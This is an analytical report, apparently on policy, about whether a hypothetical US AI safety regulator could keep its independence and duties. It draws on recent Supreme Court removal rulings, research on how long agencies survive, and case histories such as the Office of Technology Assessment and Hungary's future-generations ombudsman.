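Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Kagan and Ketanji Brown Jackson, thought the 1935 precedent should have settled the case. The FTC of 1935 already investigated companies, made rules and brought enforcement actions. If Congress had since given it too much power, the Court could have struck down the additional powers and kept the commissioners' protection against dismissal.

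She also disputed the history. The Constitution mentions removal only in connection with impeachment, and Congress has been creating commissions with for-cause protection since 1887, with more than a dozen presidents agreeing. She argued that the members who debated removal in 1789 were deciding whether the President had the power at all, and did not consider whether Congress could limit the grounds for removal. Roberts thought the two questions were the same, reasoning that Congress cannot restrict a power that comes from the Constitution. His answer works only if the Constitution grants an unlimited power, which was the point in dispute.

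Sotomayor is more persuasive when she warns that a President who can fire commissioners at will can remove everyone from the other party, even though many commissions reserve seats for members of different parties. The President can also remove commissioners before their fixed terms end. When the Court ruled, the five-seat FTC had two commissioners left.

Justice Neil Gorsuch joined the majority but worried that the President would now control the commissions' broad powers to make rules and judge disputes. Congress may have granted those powers because it expected the commissions to be independent. If Congress tried to take them back, the President could veto the bill, so Congress might need two-thirds of both houses to recover powers it had given away by a simple majority.

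The President's veto gives an AI regulator's duties some accidental protection. A President who likes controlling the regulator has a reason to veto a bill that would move its work elsewhere. This protection disappears when the President agrees with the regulator's opponents in Congress and would sign the bill.

Gorsuch wanted the courts to respond by enforcing limits on how much power Congress can delegate. He cited the nondelegation doctrine, under which Congress may not hand over its lawmaking power, and the major questions doctrine, under which an agency needs clear authority from a statute to use an extraordinary power. Judges who took his advice might strike down a law that let an AI regulator halt any model posing an "unreasonable risk". A narrower law with exact technical triggers would be more likely to survive in court, but it would become outdated sooner.

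### What the Court left undecided

Roberts declined to define the limits of executive power because the FTC was so clearly within them. He mentioned three areas that the ruling did not settle. Five justices joined this part of the opinion, but Clarence Thomas supported only the rest.

- Bodies without executive power. Congress has chartered organisations as varied as the Boy Scouts of America and Georgetown University, and nobody thinks the President may dismiss their leaders.
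- Courts outside the ordinary federal judiciary, such as the Tax Court. Congress created these under powers other than Article III of the Constitution, which gives ordinary federal judges their life tenure.
- The Federal Reserve, to the extent that it continues the tradition of the early national banks.

The second area offers little protection to an AI regulator. The Supreme Court said only that such courts raise different questions, and it treated the FTC's power to decide cases against companies as executive. It would probably treat an AI regulator's halt proceedings the same way, even if Congress called them a "tribunal".

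The ruling also did not directly address inferior officers, who work under a more senior official. A testing director appointed by a Cabinet secretary might be one. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Court has twice allowed Congress to restrict the removal of certain officers appointed by department heads, but that *Slaughter* puts those precedents in doubt. At the hearing, the government's lawyer accepted that the logic of his argument extended to inferior officers. Even if the testing director's protection from removal survived, the President could still remove the secretary above her.

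### The Federal Reserve case

*Trump v. Cook*, decided the same day by five votes to four, concerned Lisa Cook, one of the Federal Reserve's seven governors. Governors serve fourteen years unless the President removes them "for cause", and Cook's term runs until 2038, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Supreme Court Blocks President From Firing Federal Reserve Governor Lisa Cook* (2026). In August 2025 Trump announced her removal over allegations that she had committed mortgage fraud before she took office. She sued, and a trial judge let her stay in her post during the case. The government asked the Supreme Court to suspend that order.

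The government did not dispute that Congress could protect the governors. It argued that the President alone decides what counts as cause and that no court may review his decision. According to the Supreme Court's official summary, accepting this position would in effect have turned for-cause protection into at-will employment.

According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026), the majority decided that courts may review a governor's removal and may order that she stay in office during the review if she meets the usual test for a temporary order. Before removing her, the President must tell her the charges and give her a chance to answer them with argument and evidence. An exchange of documents may be enough, and she is not entitled to a trial or a meeting with him. Trump had not given Cook this opportunity.

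The majority left the meaning of "cause" largely open. It found the government's definition, which covered any concern about a governor's conduct, ability, fitness or competence, too lenient, and Cook's, which was close to the FTC's list of faults, too strict. The threshold must be substantial and will depend partly on how serious the misconduct is and how closely it relates to the governor's work. Semafor's *Supreme Court punts on future Fed firings* cites a former Treasury official who said it remains to be seen how Trump would fare if he tried again. Axios' *2 Supreme Court rulings treat the Fed as an exception* (2026) reports that Trump called the decision procedural and promised to renew the effort immediately.

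The ruling therefore kept Cook in office during her lawsuit without deciding whether Trump could eventually remove her. It also protects the governors only from the President. Congress could repeal the for-cause clause by an ordinary law, as the Congressional Research Service points out, and the decision does not stop Congress from giving the Federal Reserve's duties to another body.

The majority cited history to justify treating the Federal Reserve differently. The First and Second Banks of the United States, which the Federal Reserve's defenders regard as its ancestors, operated largely outside presidential control. Brookings' *Fed independence after Trump v. Cook* explains that the President could appoint only a fifth of their directors and that private investors owned most of the shares. It adds that Roberts's reasoning on this point was not very extensive. Justice Amy Coney Barrett,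 who dissented in *Cook* and joined the majority in *Slaughter*, saw "serious tension" between the two decisions.

An AI regulator would find this exception difficult to use because the Court relied on the founders' own practice, and it is hard to think of an eighteenth-century precedent for an institution that tests AI models. The regulator could argue, as the Federal Reserve's supporters do, that political interference in its decisions would be dangerous, but that argument would not supply the missing precedent.

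### Which AI duties are executive

*Slaughter* makes it fairly clear that a regulator exercises executive power if it can compel developers to do things. Roberts wrote that an agency exercises such power when it carries out Congress's instructions "against private parties". The table applies his reasoning to duties that a body like the imaginary AI Safety Commission might have. The last column is a prediction, since no court has ruled on such a body.

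| Duty | Closest comparison in *Slaughter* | Could Congress protect the head from dismissal? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordering a halt to training or release | Orders that companies must obey | Almost certainly not |
| Licensing models or fining developers | Deciding cases and seeking penalties | Almost certainly not |
| Setting binding safety standards | Rules with the force of law | Almost certainly not |
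| Investigating whether developers broke the law | Checking that businesses comply | Probably not |
| Testing models and reporting to Congress | Gathering information for the legislature | Possibly |

A body with all these duties would fall under the President's control, because what survives of *Humphrey's Executor* covers only agencies with no executive power. Congress is free to divide an agency's duties, but to keep the tester independent it would have to give the power to order a halt to someone else, whom the President can dismiss. The President's appointee could then ignore the tester's findings, but only after Congress had seen them.

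The best support for an independent tester is the opinion's reference to *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976). Leaders of Congress had chosen some members of the Federal Election Commission, and the Court held in that case that such a commission could not enforce the law, because enforcement belongs to the executive. But it could gather and publish information, which Congress could have asked one of its own committees to do. Roberts repeated the distinction in *Slaughter*, contrasting the power to sue with powers "of an investigative and informative nature". He also wrote that Congress may set up independent agencies "to assist it with its functions". A laboratory that tests AI models to help legislators decide whether to pass a law seems to fit that description.

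The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, is an existing model of what Congress can protect. Its head serves a fifteen-year term and does not answer to the President. In 1986 the Supreme Court struck down a law that gave the head of the office a say in cutting the federal budget. The Court held that an official whom Congress can remove cannot hold executive power, but he kept his auditing work.

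Other parts of *Slaughter* suggest the opposite. In criticising the 1935 decision, Roberts described the powers to investigate and prosecute as "quintessentially executive". He also cited the FTC's investigations of businesses as one reason it was an executive agency. Sotomayor's dissent listed the Chemical Safety Board, which investigates chemical accidents, among the commissions likely to come under the President's control. A dissent is weak evidence of what a majority meant, and dissenting judges often describe a ruling as broadly as they can. But the board's work is close to what an AI accident investigator would do, and Roberts did not say she was wrong to include it.

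These passages are easier to reconcile if the purpose of an investigation matters. The FTC investigates whether companies have broken the law and can then act against them. A body that investigates to help Congress write better laws is doing the work *Buckley* described. On that reading, an AI tester would have a stronger claim to protection if it reported to Congress, published its results and had no part in punishing developers.

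Compulsory testing is the difficult case. A tester needs no power over developers who volunteer their models, but if the law requires developers to hand over every model before release, someone has to act against those who refuse. Even if Congress gave that job to the Justice Department, a court might decide that a testing body entitled to demand a company's most valuable software is executing the law. *Buckley* is only partly reassuring, because a congressional committee can demand documents for an inquiry but does not normally run a permanent inspection system for an industry.

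Even if the courts accepted the independent tester, this would protect its work only from the President's power of dismissal. The argument for its independence is that it helps Congress, but Congress can decide that it no longer wants that help.

### Protection without for-cause rules

Congress can still regulate how an agency makes decisions. The Congressional Research Service suggests quorum rules, which prevent a commission from acting with too few members, and supermajority rules, which could require support from at least one member of the other party. The Senate can also refuse to confirm the President's nominees. Congress could also rely on private auditors, since they are not federal officers.

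The effect of a quorum rule depends on whether the commission must vote to stop a release or to allow one. Suppose the imaginary Commission needs three members to order a halt, and the President dismisses three of its five. The Commission can no longer order a halt, and developers may release their models. If the law instead forbids release until the Commission has approved a model, the same dismissals prevent every release, which gives developers a reason to press the President to fill the seats. This design could also turn developers against the approval requirement.

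### The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has lost several kinds of protection, one after another. Congress created it in 2010, after the financial crisis, and gave it consumer-protection duties that had belonged to several other agencies. Its single director served a five-year term, and the President could dismiss the director only for cause. The Bureau got its money from the Federal Reserve, up to a cap, so it did not have to ask Congress for a budget each year.

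The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau lost its director's for-cause protection first. In *Seila Law v. CFPB* (2020), the Court held by five votes to four that Congress could not give such protection to an agency's sole head. The justices removed the clause but left the Bureau and its duties in place. Roberts suggested then that Congress could solve the problem by turning the Bureau into a multimember commission, as Sotomayor recalled in *Slaughter*, but *Slaughter* has made that solution useless.

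In May 2024 the Court upheld the Bureau's funding arrangement by seven votes to two, rejecting lenders' argument that the Constitution required Congress to control the Bureau's money more closely. Thomas wrote that an appropriation need only be a law that authorises spending from a particular source for stated purposes. The ruling allowed Congress to fund the Bureau this way but did not entitle the Bureau to keep the money. In July 2025 Congress cut the maximum the Bureau could draw by almost half, from 12 to 6.5 per cent of the Federal Reserve's 2009 operating expenses, adjusted for rising costs, while leaving its duties in place. Congress made the cut in a budget law, which the Senate could pass by a simple majority.

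The executive had meanwhile tried to stop much of the Bureau's work. In February 2025 the acting director, Russell Vought, told staff to halt nearly all their activities, and the administration prepared to dismiss most employees. The employees' union and several other groups sued, arguing that only Congress could close an agency it had created. In March a federal judge, Amy Berman Jackson, blocked the mass dismissals and ordered the Bureau to continue the work the law required.

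An appeals panel overturned Jackson's order in August 2025 by two votes to one. It held that claims about lost jobs belonged in the civil service system and that the other plaintiffs had not challenged a specific, final decision that a court could review. In December the full appeals court set aside the panel's ruling and agreed to rehear the case. By then the administration had also argued that the Bureau could not draw money while the Federal Reserve was running at a loss, because the law let the Bureau draw only on the Federal Reserve's earnings. Jackson rejected that argument on 30 December.

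*Slaughter* lets the President dismiss an official who insists on performing a statutory duty, but the duty remains in the law, and the ruling does not decide whether the executive may leave it undone. Roberts based the President's power to dismiss partly on the President's obligation to see that the laws are carried out. He also cited a precedent that lets the executive choose how aggressively to pursue lawbreakers. The wording of an AI regulator's duties would therefore matter a great deal. A President's appointee can lawfully investigate very few developers if the law says that the Commission "may investigate" them. But if the Commission must test every model submitted to it within sixty days and publish the results, a court can see when it has failed. The Bureau's case suggests that the law should also specify who may sue over such a failure.

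## Statistical studies of how long agencies and programmes last

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's history shows what can happen to one agency but not how common such losses are. Political scientists have tried to measure this by listing hundreds of agencies and recording when each ended. Most of this work covers the US federal government, and most of it counts closures of organisations rather than losses of duties.

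### The hazard rate

A hazard rate is the chance that an agency or programme that exists at the start of a year will end during that year. Suppose 100 agencies open on the same day and have a hazard rate of 2 per cent. Two would close in the first year, and 2 per cent of the remaining 98 would close in the second. After 25 years about 60 per cent would be left (0.98 to the power of 25), and half would be gone after about 34 years. With a hazard rate of 4 per cent, about 36 per cent would be left after 25 years, and half would be gone after about 17.

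Researchers use hazard rates partly because many agencies are still open when the data end. If an agency founded in 1990 is still open when the data end in 1997, researchers know only that it lasted at least seven years. They would overestimate how long agencies last if they assumed it never closed, and underestimate it if they left the agency out. With a survival model, they can count its seven years without closure and don't have to assume whether or when it closed later.

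### Why Kaufman and Lewis reached opposite impressions

Kaufman made the first well-known count of agency survival in *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976). He found that about 15 per cent of the organisations inside US executive departments in 1923 had ended by 1973, and concluded that agencies were generally quite durable, though not immortal.

*The Politics of Agency Termination* (Lewis, 2002) lists the federal agencies created between 1946 and 1997, excluding advisory, multilateral, educational and research bodies. Of these 426 agencies, 251 had ended by the close of 1997. The paper gives this share as 62 per cent, but the counts come to 59 per cent, which is also the figure in The Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths*.

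The gap is even larger in yearly terms. A loss of 15 per cent over fifty years works out to about a third of 1 per cent a year. Lewis counted 251 endings in 6,550 years of agency life, or nearly 4 per cent a year, which is more than ten times as high.

Much of the difference comes from which agencies each study included. An agency founded in 1935 and closed in 1945 appears in neither of Kaufman's two lists. His 1923 list also omits agencies that had closed before that year. Lewis followed each agency from its creation, so he included short-lived ones such as the Council on Economic Policy, which was created in 1973 and absorbed by another body a year later.

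Kaufman also looked only at agencies inside the executive departments, where Lewis thought they might be safer than elsewhere. Lewis's own sample may make agencies look more fragile than a typical regulator would be. Executive action rather than statute created more than half of his agencies, and he found that those were about twice as likely to end as agencies created by statute. Kaufman had found no such difference, but he had only 27 endings, too few to detect much.

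Lewis and Kaufman therefore measured different populations. An AI regulator with a founding statute would probably face a lower risk of termination than Lewis's average, and Kaufman's figure would be a poor estimate of that risk in its first years.

### Changes of power

Lewis tested whether agencies were more likely to be ended when their opponents held office. He had no direct record of who opposed each agency, so he assumed that Republicans were more likely to end agencies created under Democrats, and vice versa. For each year an agency existed, he recorded whether the presidency and the House of Representatives had changed party since its creation. He also controlled for war, unemployment, and whether the agency was meant to be temporary.

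A president from the other party raised the hazard by about 67 per cent. The hazard was about twice as high when one party held both the presidency and Congress as when the parties shared power, since divided government usually leaves an agency's defenders in control of the presidency or part of Congress. A change of majority in the House had no clear effect by itself. Lewis estimated the largest increase, 236 per cent, for agencies that were created while one party controlled both branches and later faced a government fully controlled by the other.

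That would raise the yearly risk of termination from 2 per cent to almost 7 per cent for an agency with a normal hazard of 2 per cent. Its chance of surviving a four-year presidential term would fall from about 92 per cent to 76 per cent. Most agencies would still survive the term, but a regulator meant to operate for thirty years will probably face several hostile governments.

In Britain, ministers have also tended to close agencies that earlier ministers created. Among executive agencies between 1989 and 2012, heavy media attention strengthened this tendency. Missing performance targets was not associated with a greater risk of closure, so good performance evidently gives an agency little protection. The replacements performed no better than the agencies they replaced.

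### Do insulated agencies last longer?

In a later paper, *The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management*, Lewis (2004) used almost the same list of agencies to test whether insulation from the president helped them survive. He recorded several features of each agency and estimated its chance of lasting fifty years with and without them, holding its other characteristics constant. The table gives his main estimates. Budget review means that the White House budget office approves an agency's budget request before Congress sees it.

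| Feature | Share of agencies with it | Estimated chance of lasting fifty years |
|---|---|---|
| Created by statute | 42% | 20 to 30 percentage points higher than for agencies created by executive action |
| Exempt from normal budget review | 9% | About 60%, against 20% without the exemption |
| Leaders serve fixed terms | 14% | About 35%, against 25% without fixed terms |
| Limit on members from one party | 5% | More than twice as high as without the limit |

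Lewis also found that regulatory agencies had about a 48 per cent chance of lasting fifty years, compared with 25 per cent for other agencies. Boards and commissions were less likely to survive than agencies with a single head unless their members also had fixed terms and there were limits on how many could come from one party, so giving an AI regulator several members might not help it survive on that basis alone.

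The fifty-year estimates are less certain than they look because they depend heavily on the curve that Lewis fitted to shorter lives. The data cover 52 years, so only agencies created at the very start could have reached fifty before the record stopped.

The result for fixed terms is the weakest. It passes only a lenient statistical test, and fails even that in some of Lewis's alternative models. Lewis points out that many agencies have several of these features at once, which makes their effects hard to separate.

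The estimated effect of exemption from budget review is large, but Lewis could not tell when each agency gained its exemption, so he counted an agency as exempt if it had the exemption at any point. Most exempt agencies had it from the start, but an agency that lasts forty years has more chances to gain an exemption than one that closes after three. Some of the apparent benefit may therefore arise because lasting longer helps agencies gain exemptions, not because exemptions help them last.

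Even if the estimates are right, the reason insulated agencies last longer matters to a regulator worried about the legislature. Lewis argues that they stay closer to what Congress wants because the president has less influence over them. A president can pull an ordinary agency away from the views of the middle member of Congress, who may then support closing it. Lewis assumed this rather than testing it directly, because nobody had a measure for comparing agencies' policies across the whole government. His indirect evidence is that fixed terms and party limits seem to lengthen an agency's life although they do not make it harder to close. That evidence depends on the weak result for fixed terms and on the 23 agencies that had party limits.

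If Lewis is right, an agency's insulation from the president helps it survive because Congress is content with its work. Such insulation would do little to protect an AI regulator whose main opponents are in Congress.

Lewis's estimates also predate *Slaughter*. He recorded fixed terms and party limits but did not test for-cause protection separately, so part of the benefit he found for fixed terms may have come from for-cause protection, which many commissions can no longer rely on.

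### Risk by age

People often assume that agencies become safer as they age because they gather supporters. The economist Anthony Downs wrote in 1967 that "the older a bureau is, the less likely it is to die". Theories of agency design suggest instead that the danger should grow, because the coalition that created the agency is strongest at the beginning and breaks up later.

Carpenter and Lewis (2004), in *Political Learning from Rare Events*, proposed a third pattern, in which an agency's risk of closure starts low, rises as failures add up, and then falls. Politicians cannot easily tell whether a new agency is competent or loyal, so they learn from occasional bad news, such as a scandal or a safety failure. Because closing an agency is expensive and nearly impossible to undo, they have a reason to wait after the first failure to see whether another follows. Agencies that survive this period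 should be the better ones and face less risk.

They tested this on 398 of Lewis's agencies, leaving out the temporary ones. The hazard rose and then fell, as they had predicted, but they could not determine precisely when it peaked. They give the peak as five years in the abstract and twelve in the conclusion. When they estimated each year separately, the hazard was highest in the second and fifth years, which were too close to tell apart.

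Those yearly estimates support the fall better than the rise. The hazard in year five was clearly higher than in several later years, but it was higher than in the first year only by a lenient standard. Their other models also supported a rise followed by a fall.

For the imaginary AI Safety Commission, this would make roughly the first decade the most dangerous. A six-year ban on transferring its testing duty would cover a peak in risk at year five but expire before one at year twelve. The learning process might also be harsher for a safety regulator than for most agencies, because legislators hear about the accidents it misses but seldom about those it prevents.

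Carpenter and Lewis also found that agencies were less likely to close when the government was running a large deficit. This is surprising, since politicians usually say that closing an agency saves money. They attribute the finding to the short-run costs of closure, which include severance pay, moving staff and setting up whatever replaces the agency. When they allowed for the number of new agencies created each year, the effect became smaller, and in one model it was no longer statistically significant. The finding applies only to closure, not to budget cuts at agencies that stay open.

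### Outside supporters

Agencies may also survive because people outside government fight for them. *Policy Networks and the US Congressional Efforts to Terminate* (2012) compares four agencies that Congress targeted in the 1980s and 1990s. Congress eliminated the Civil Aeronautics Board, the Interstate Commerce Commission and the Office of Technology Assessment, but the National Endowment for the Arts survived. The article attributes part of the difference to the strength of the network of groups around each agency.

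Four cases cannot establish how large this effect is, but they show what is missing from the bigger studies. Lewis wrote that he would ideally have measured how much support each agency had from the people it served, but he had no such measure and used the type of work the agency did instead. The Office of Technology Assessment belonged to Congress and was exempt from the president's budget review. Congress closed it even though this gave it one of the features most strongly linked to survival in Lewis's results.

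High closure rates also do not show that government is unusually stable or unstable compared with other organisations. Glor (2013) searched for studies of how often organisations end and found 33, of which 21 passed both of her tests for inclusion. She expected private firms to have the highest average rate, but the US federal government did. Such comparisons depend on what each researcher counts as an ending, which is a serious problem in studies of government agencies.

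### What the studies can show about reassignment

Lewis took his data on when agencies ended from an appendix to the official handbook of the US government. He counted an agency as terminated if it disappeared with all its functions, or if its name, location and functions all changed. He did not count agencies that only changed their name or moved intact into a larger body. This is sensible for studying organisations but gives odd results for tracing what happened to a duty. The table applies these rules to the imaginary Commission.

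| What the legislature does | Effect on model testing | How Lewis would record it |
|---|---|---|
| Gives testing to the trade ministry and leaves the Commission open | The Commission loses the duty | Survival |
| Moves the whole Commission into the trade ministry | The Commission keeps the duty but may lose its independence | Survival |
| Cuts the budget for testers to almost nothing | The duty remains only in law | Survival |
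| Replaces the Commission with a stronger safety authority that has a new name, location and extra powers | A more powerful body holds the duty | Termination |

The last row matches a real case, the creation of the Drug Enforcement Administration, which ended four separate narcotics agencies. Lewis counted all four as terminations, although the change reflected a stronger commitment to policing drugs. He could not separate such cases from hostile closures and argued that both undid the original design.

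He also acknowledged a wider limit, writing that he measured "the durability of organizational structure not function". He noted that in almost every termination the agency's functions went to new or existing bodies, because the federal government rarely gives up a task it has taken on. Programmes therefore tend to outlast the organisations that run them. In 1996 the Energy Secretary, Hazel O'Leary, told Congress that most of her department's programmes would continue even if Congress abolished the department. She had an obvious interest in saying so, but Carpenter and Lewis cite other researchers who make the same point.

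Lewis's figures contain some evidence about reassignment. If 59 per cent of postwar agencies ended and most of their work went elsewhere, many duties were reassigned. But he could not count cases like those in the empty-shell rulings, where an office stays open but loses its duties. Data of this kind would have counted the office of Minnesota's treasurer as surviving throughout 1985 and 1986, although the treasurer had almost nothing to do.

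Carpenter and Lewis left out cases of what they called de facto termination, in which an agency still exists in law but budget cuts have made it ineffective. They did so mainly because they thought such cases were rare and often a first step towards formal closure. Neither reason is fully convincing. They gave no count to show that these cases are rare, and they could not have got one from a list of formal closures. Even if many weakened agencies later close, those that stay weak for decades still appear in the data as successes.

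Some later researchers count an agency's absorption by another body, or its replacement by a successor with a new structure, as well as outright closure. This captures more reorganisations but still tracks the organisation rather than its duties. Research on changes of mission comes closer to tracking duties. Among 142 independent federal agencies, those that changed their mission proactively were more likely to end, while those that kept it the same were not clearly safer. However, a change of mission may add duties as well as remove them. This research also treats the change as a possible cause of an agency's ending, whereas a study of reassignment would look for the causes of the change itself.

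A better study would track individual duties. A researcher could list each task in an agency's founding law and record every year who held it, whether it was still compulsory, and how many people worked on it. The Commission would have four records, one for each of its duties, and these would show the loss of testing even if the other three duties continued. This would take much more work than reading an appendix of closed agencies, and researchers would have to agree on when an amended duty had become a different duty. But it would estimate the risk of losing a duty, which is the risk a regulator's supporters care about.

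### Support at birth

The other difficulty is that legislatures do not choose at random which agencies to insulate. Suppose Congress creates two agencies in the same year, one with fixed terms by 90 votes out of 100 and the other without fixed terms by 51. If the first lasts longer, researchers using a statistical model may attribute this to the fixed terms when the cause was wider support in Congress.

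Lewis tested this objection in several ways, and his conclusions held each time. He controlled for whether different parties held Congress and the presidency when each agency began. In other versions he used the ideological distance between the president and the House, the size of the majority, how long it had held power and how many seats had changed hands at the last election. He also compared agencies created in the same year with one another.

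These checks deal well with the possibility that insulated agencies began in calmer or more favourable years, but much less well with differences in support for particular agencies. Agencies created in the same year have the same scores for divided government and the size of the majority, so these measures can't distinguish an agency approved with 90 votes from one approved with 51. The type of work an agency does is the closest substitute for a measure of its support, but a rough one, since two regulators can have very different levels of support.

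Lewis's estimates could also be biased in the opposite direction. A common theory is that politicians insulate an agency when they expect their opponents to win power and attack it. Insulated agencies would then start with more enemies than average, and the estimates would understate how much the protection helps. Without a measure of each agency's original support, researchers cannot tell which bias is larger.

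Researchers would learn more from a change in protection that was unrelated to an agency's popularity. *Slaughter* may provide one, because the Court's reasoning threatens for-cause protection at many commissions at once, regardless of their support in Congress. Over the next decade, researchers could compare the fate of those commissions with that of agencies that never had the protection. The comparison would be imperfect because the two groups already differ in age and work. It would also repeat the old mistake if it recorded only which commissions closed and not which lost their duties.

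## Case histories of offices that lost their duties

Legislatures in the United States, Israel, Hungary and Mexico have ended or weakened independent bodies by cutting off funding, leaving a post vacant, placing one official under another, or amending the constitution. The histories of single offices show what votes each method required and what happened to the work afterwards, details that datasets of closed agencies seldom record. In 1974 the US Congress also broke up the Atomic Energy Commission, but it did so to make safety regulation more independent.

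### The US Office of Technology Assessment

Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972 to study the likely benefits and harms of new technologies. OTA advised Congress and had no power over companies, and the law barred it from running laboratories. A board of six senators and six representatives, divided equally between the parties, set its policies and chose its director for a term of up to six years. OTA produced about 750 studies and other papers in just over two decades, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*.

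Republicans won control of both houses of Congress in 1994 and promised to cut the legislature's own spending. Ron Packard, who chaired the House subcommittee responsible for that budget, argued that the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) duplicated work that the Congressional Research Service and the General Accounting Office (now the Government Accountability Office) could do. He conceded that OTA "has done a good job". Critics also had older complaints. A full study could take 18 months or more, and Congress had sometimes already decided by then. In 1984 the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, accused some OTA staff of trying to discredit President Reagan's missile defence plan, although it praised the office's quality controls in the same paper.

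Packard's bill for 1996 gave OTA no money. Amo Houghton, the Republican who chaired OTA's board, proposed moving the office into the Library of Congress with $15 million a year, about a third less than before. *Office of Technology Assessment Survives First Vote* (1995), a bulletin from the American Institute of Physics, reports that in June the House accepted Houghton's plan by 228 to 201 as a change to a Democratic amendment, but then rejected the amendment itself by 213 to 214. Democrats protested that Republican leaders had ignored two Democrats who were still trying to vote. The leaders agreed to cancel the result, and the next day the House voted 220 to 204 to keep OTA.

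Before that last vote, Packard told members that the Speaker strongly opposed the rescue and that it would take $16.5 million from the Library of Congress (Congressional Record, *Legislative Branch Appropriations Act, 1996*, 1995). Members who wanted to save OTA therefore had to vote to cut funding for another institution that many of them valued.

In July the Senate voted 54 to 45 against a similar rescue, although the Republicans Orrin Hatch and Ted Stevens were among its sponsors (AIP's *Senate Votes to Terminate OTA; Action Shifts to Conference Committee* (1995)). Negotiators from the two houses then agreed to close the office. Packard presented their bill, which had total spending of $2.18 billion and a claimed saving of $22 million from the closure (Congressional Record's *Conference Report on H.R. 1854, Legislative Branch Appropriations Act, 1996* (1995)). Members could no longer vote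 on OTA separately, and few would reject the whole bill over an item equal to about 1 per cent of its spending.

The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) closed on 29 September 1995. President Clinton vetoed the bill in October for reasons unrelated to OTA, and signed a replacement in November. Every member of OTA's board had spoken up for the agency, according to its *Annual Report to the Congress* (1996). Senator Edward Kennedy, the board's vice chairman, wrote in the report that "we lost narrowly on the politics".

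Congress closed OTA by ending its funding rather than repealing the 1972 law, so OTA's supporters needed a majority in both houses to save it. A statute stays in force until both houses vote to repeal it, but yearly funding stops unless both houses renew it. OTA's supporters won the House but not the Senate. If their opponents had needed both houses to vote for repeal, they might well have failed in the House.

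Congress never repealed the 1972 law that created OTA. The 1996 edition of the US Code's *Congressional findings and declaration of purpose* (1996) prints the office's founding purposes beside a note on how to dispose of its computers and files. The House approved $6 million to revive OTA in 2019, but the final budget left the money out. Tudor (2026), in *It's Time to Bring Back Congress's Nerd Squad*, suggested that AI may be a reason to try again. MeriTalk's *Bipartisan House Bill Seeks to Revive Congressional Technology Office* reports that five representatives from both parties introduced a bill on 29 October 2026 that would amend the 1972 law to rename the office and expand its work. The bill specifies no funding, according to FedScoop's *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress' tech expertise office is underway*, and similar bills failed in earlier years. Supporters can amend the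 existing statute, but they still have to win the budget vote they lost in 1995.

Some of OTA's work eventually went to the GAO, which began with a pilot study on border security in 2002 and completed 16 technology assessments by 2019. That year it set up a dedicated office and planned to expand it from 49 analysts to 140. The work is therefore still done by a body independent of the President, but as of 2020 Congress had assigned it through budget instructions rather than by statute. The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology's *Tech FUTURES Act fact sheet* (2026) proposes a law to establish the GAO's technology office in statute. In May 2026, a House committee voted 34 to 28 for a bill that would cut the GAO's budget by $200 million, to $611.9 million (Bloomberg Government's *House Committee Advances $7.3 Billion Legislative Branch Bill* (2026)). OTA's successor could therefore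 lose its funding through the same kind of budget vote that closed OTA.

### Israel's Commission for Future Generations

The Knesset, Israel's parliament, created a Commission for Future Generations in 2001 to consider how new laws would affect people in the future. An ad hoc parliamentary committee chose the commissioner, and the Speaker appointed him, according to the World Future Council (2016). The only commissioner was Shlomo Shoham, a former judge who had been legal adviser to the Knesset's constitution and law committee. His remit included the environment, natural resources and science, and he could initiate bills and comment on them.

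He could also ask for time to prepare an opinion on a bill, which could delay the bill. The World Future Council, which campaigns for such institutions, saw the Commission's influence as an informal veto over lawmaking, according to NCSDs' *National Commission for Future Generations (2001-2006) (NCFG)*.

Shoham's five-year term ended in 2006, and the Knesset did not appoint a successor. It formally abolished the Commission later, after the Commission's work had already stopped. FDSD, a British charity concerned with democracy and sustainable development, cites a researcher who attributed the abolition to the Commission's cost and to Knesset members' feeling that it had too much authority to interfere in their work. One member complained that it had made moral judgements instead of only presenting facts and a range of positions, "depriving us of our role".

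That complaint has some merit, because an unelected adviser who can delay bills does share power with elected members. But the Commission's opponents did not have to persuade a majority of this, because the Commission's work would stop when Shoham's fixed term ended unless the Knesset acted.

Shoham's supporters needed a new appointment to keep the Commission going, and they did not get one. The Knesset does not appear to have given his powers to any other body. This is the only one of the five cases in which the duties largely disappeared.

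### Hungary's ombudsman for future generations

In 2007 Hungary's parliament created an ombudsman for future generations, who dealt mainly with environmental harm. The constitution at the time let parliament elect additional ombudsmen for particular rights, but it did not name this office. Sándor Fülöp, the first ombudsman for future generations, ran his own office alongside three other independent ombudsmen.

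Hungary's 2010 election gave the Fidesz party and its ally more than two-thirds of the seats, enough to replace the constitution without opposition votes. Parliament adopted the new constitution on 18 April 2011 and it took effect on 1 January 2012, as WIPO's *Ley Fundamental de Hungría* (2011) records. Two opposition parties boycotted the vote and a third voted against. The new constitution replaced the ombudsmen with a single Commissioner for Fundamental Rights. The same reform removed the data protection supervisor, whose case later reached the EU's Court of Justice.

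Supporters of the merger argued that one office would protect rights more consistently than four. Fülöp became a deputy to the new Commissioner for Fundamental Rights and resigned in 2012, according to the Commissioner's *The Role of the Ombudsman*. Converge, a research project on sustainability, reports that his staff had fallen to four people.

The new deputy kept much of the old subject matter but lost the power to act alone. The Commissioner for Fundamental Rights' *Annual report 2012* describes the deputies as professional advisers "with no independent investigative powers". The Hungarian Parliament's *Act CXI of 2011* (2011) allows a deputy to propose that the Commissioner open an investigation or go to the Constitutional Court. The Commissioner must either do so or explain the refusal in the next annual report to parliament. Because a refusal becomes public, the deputy has some leverage,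 but the explanation may come months after an investigation would have been useful.

In one respect the work now has a higher legal rank, because the new constitution itself gives the Commissioner's deputies the task of protecting future generations, according to the Library of the Hungarian Parliament's *The State Audit Office*. The deputy may still use the title "Ombudsman for Future Generations". Parliament still elects the deputy, but the Commissioner now makes the nomination. A reader who checked only whether the constitution mentioned the duty would conclude that the reform had strengthened it.

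The deputy's work also depends on the Commissioner's own independence. The Hungarian Helsinki Committee, a human rights organisation, notes that the Commissioner's office received the top international accreditation for human rights institutions in 2014. The accrediting body downgraded it in 2022 over concerns about its independence and its work on sensitive issues. But the loss of the separate office should not be exaggerated, because Converge thought that even that office had limited influence on legislation.

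### Mexico's autonomous bodies

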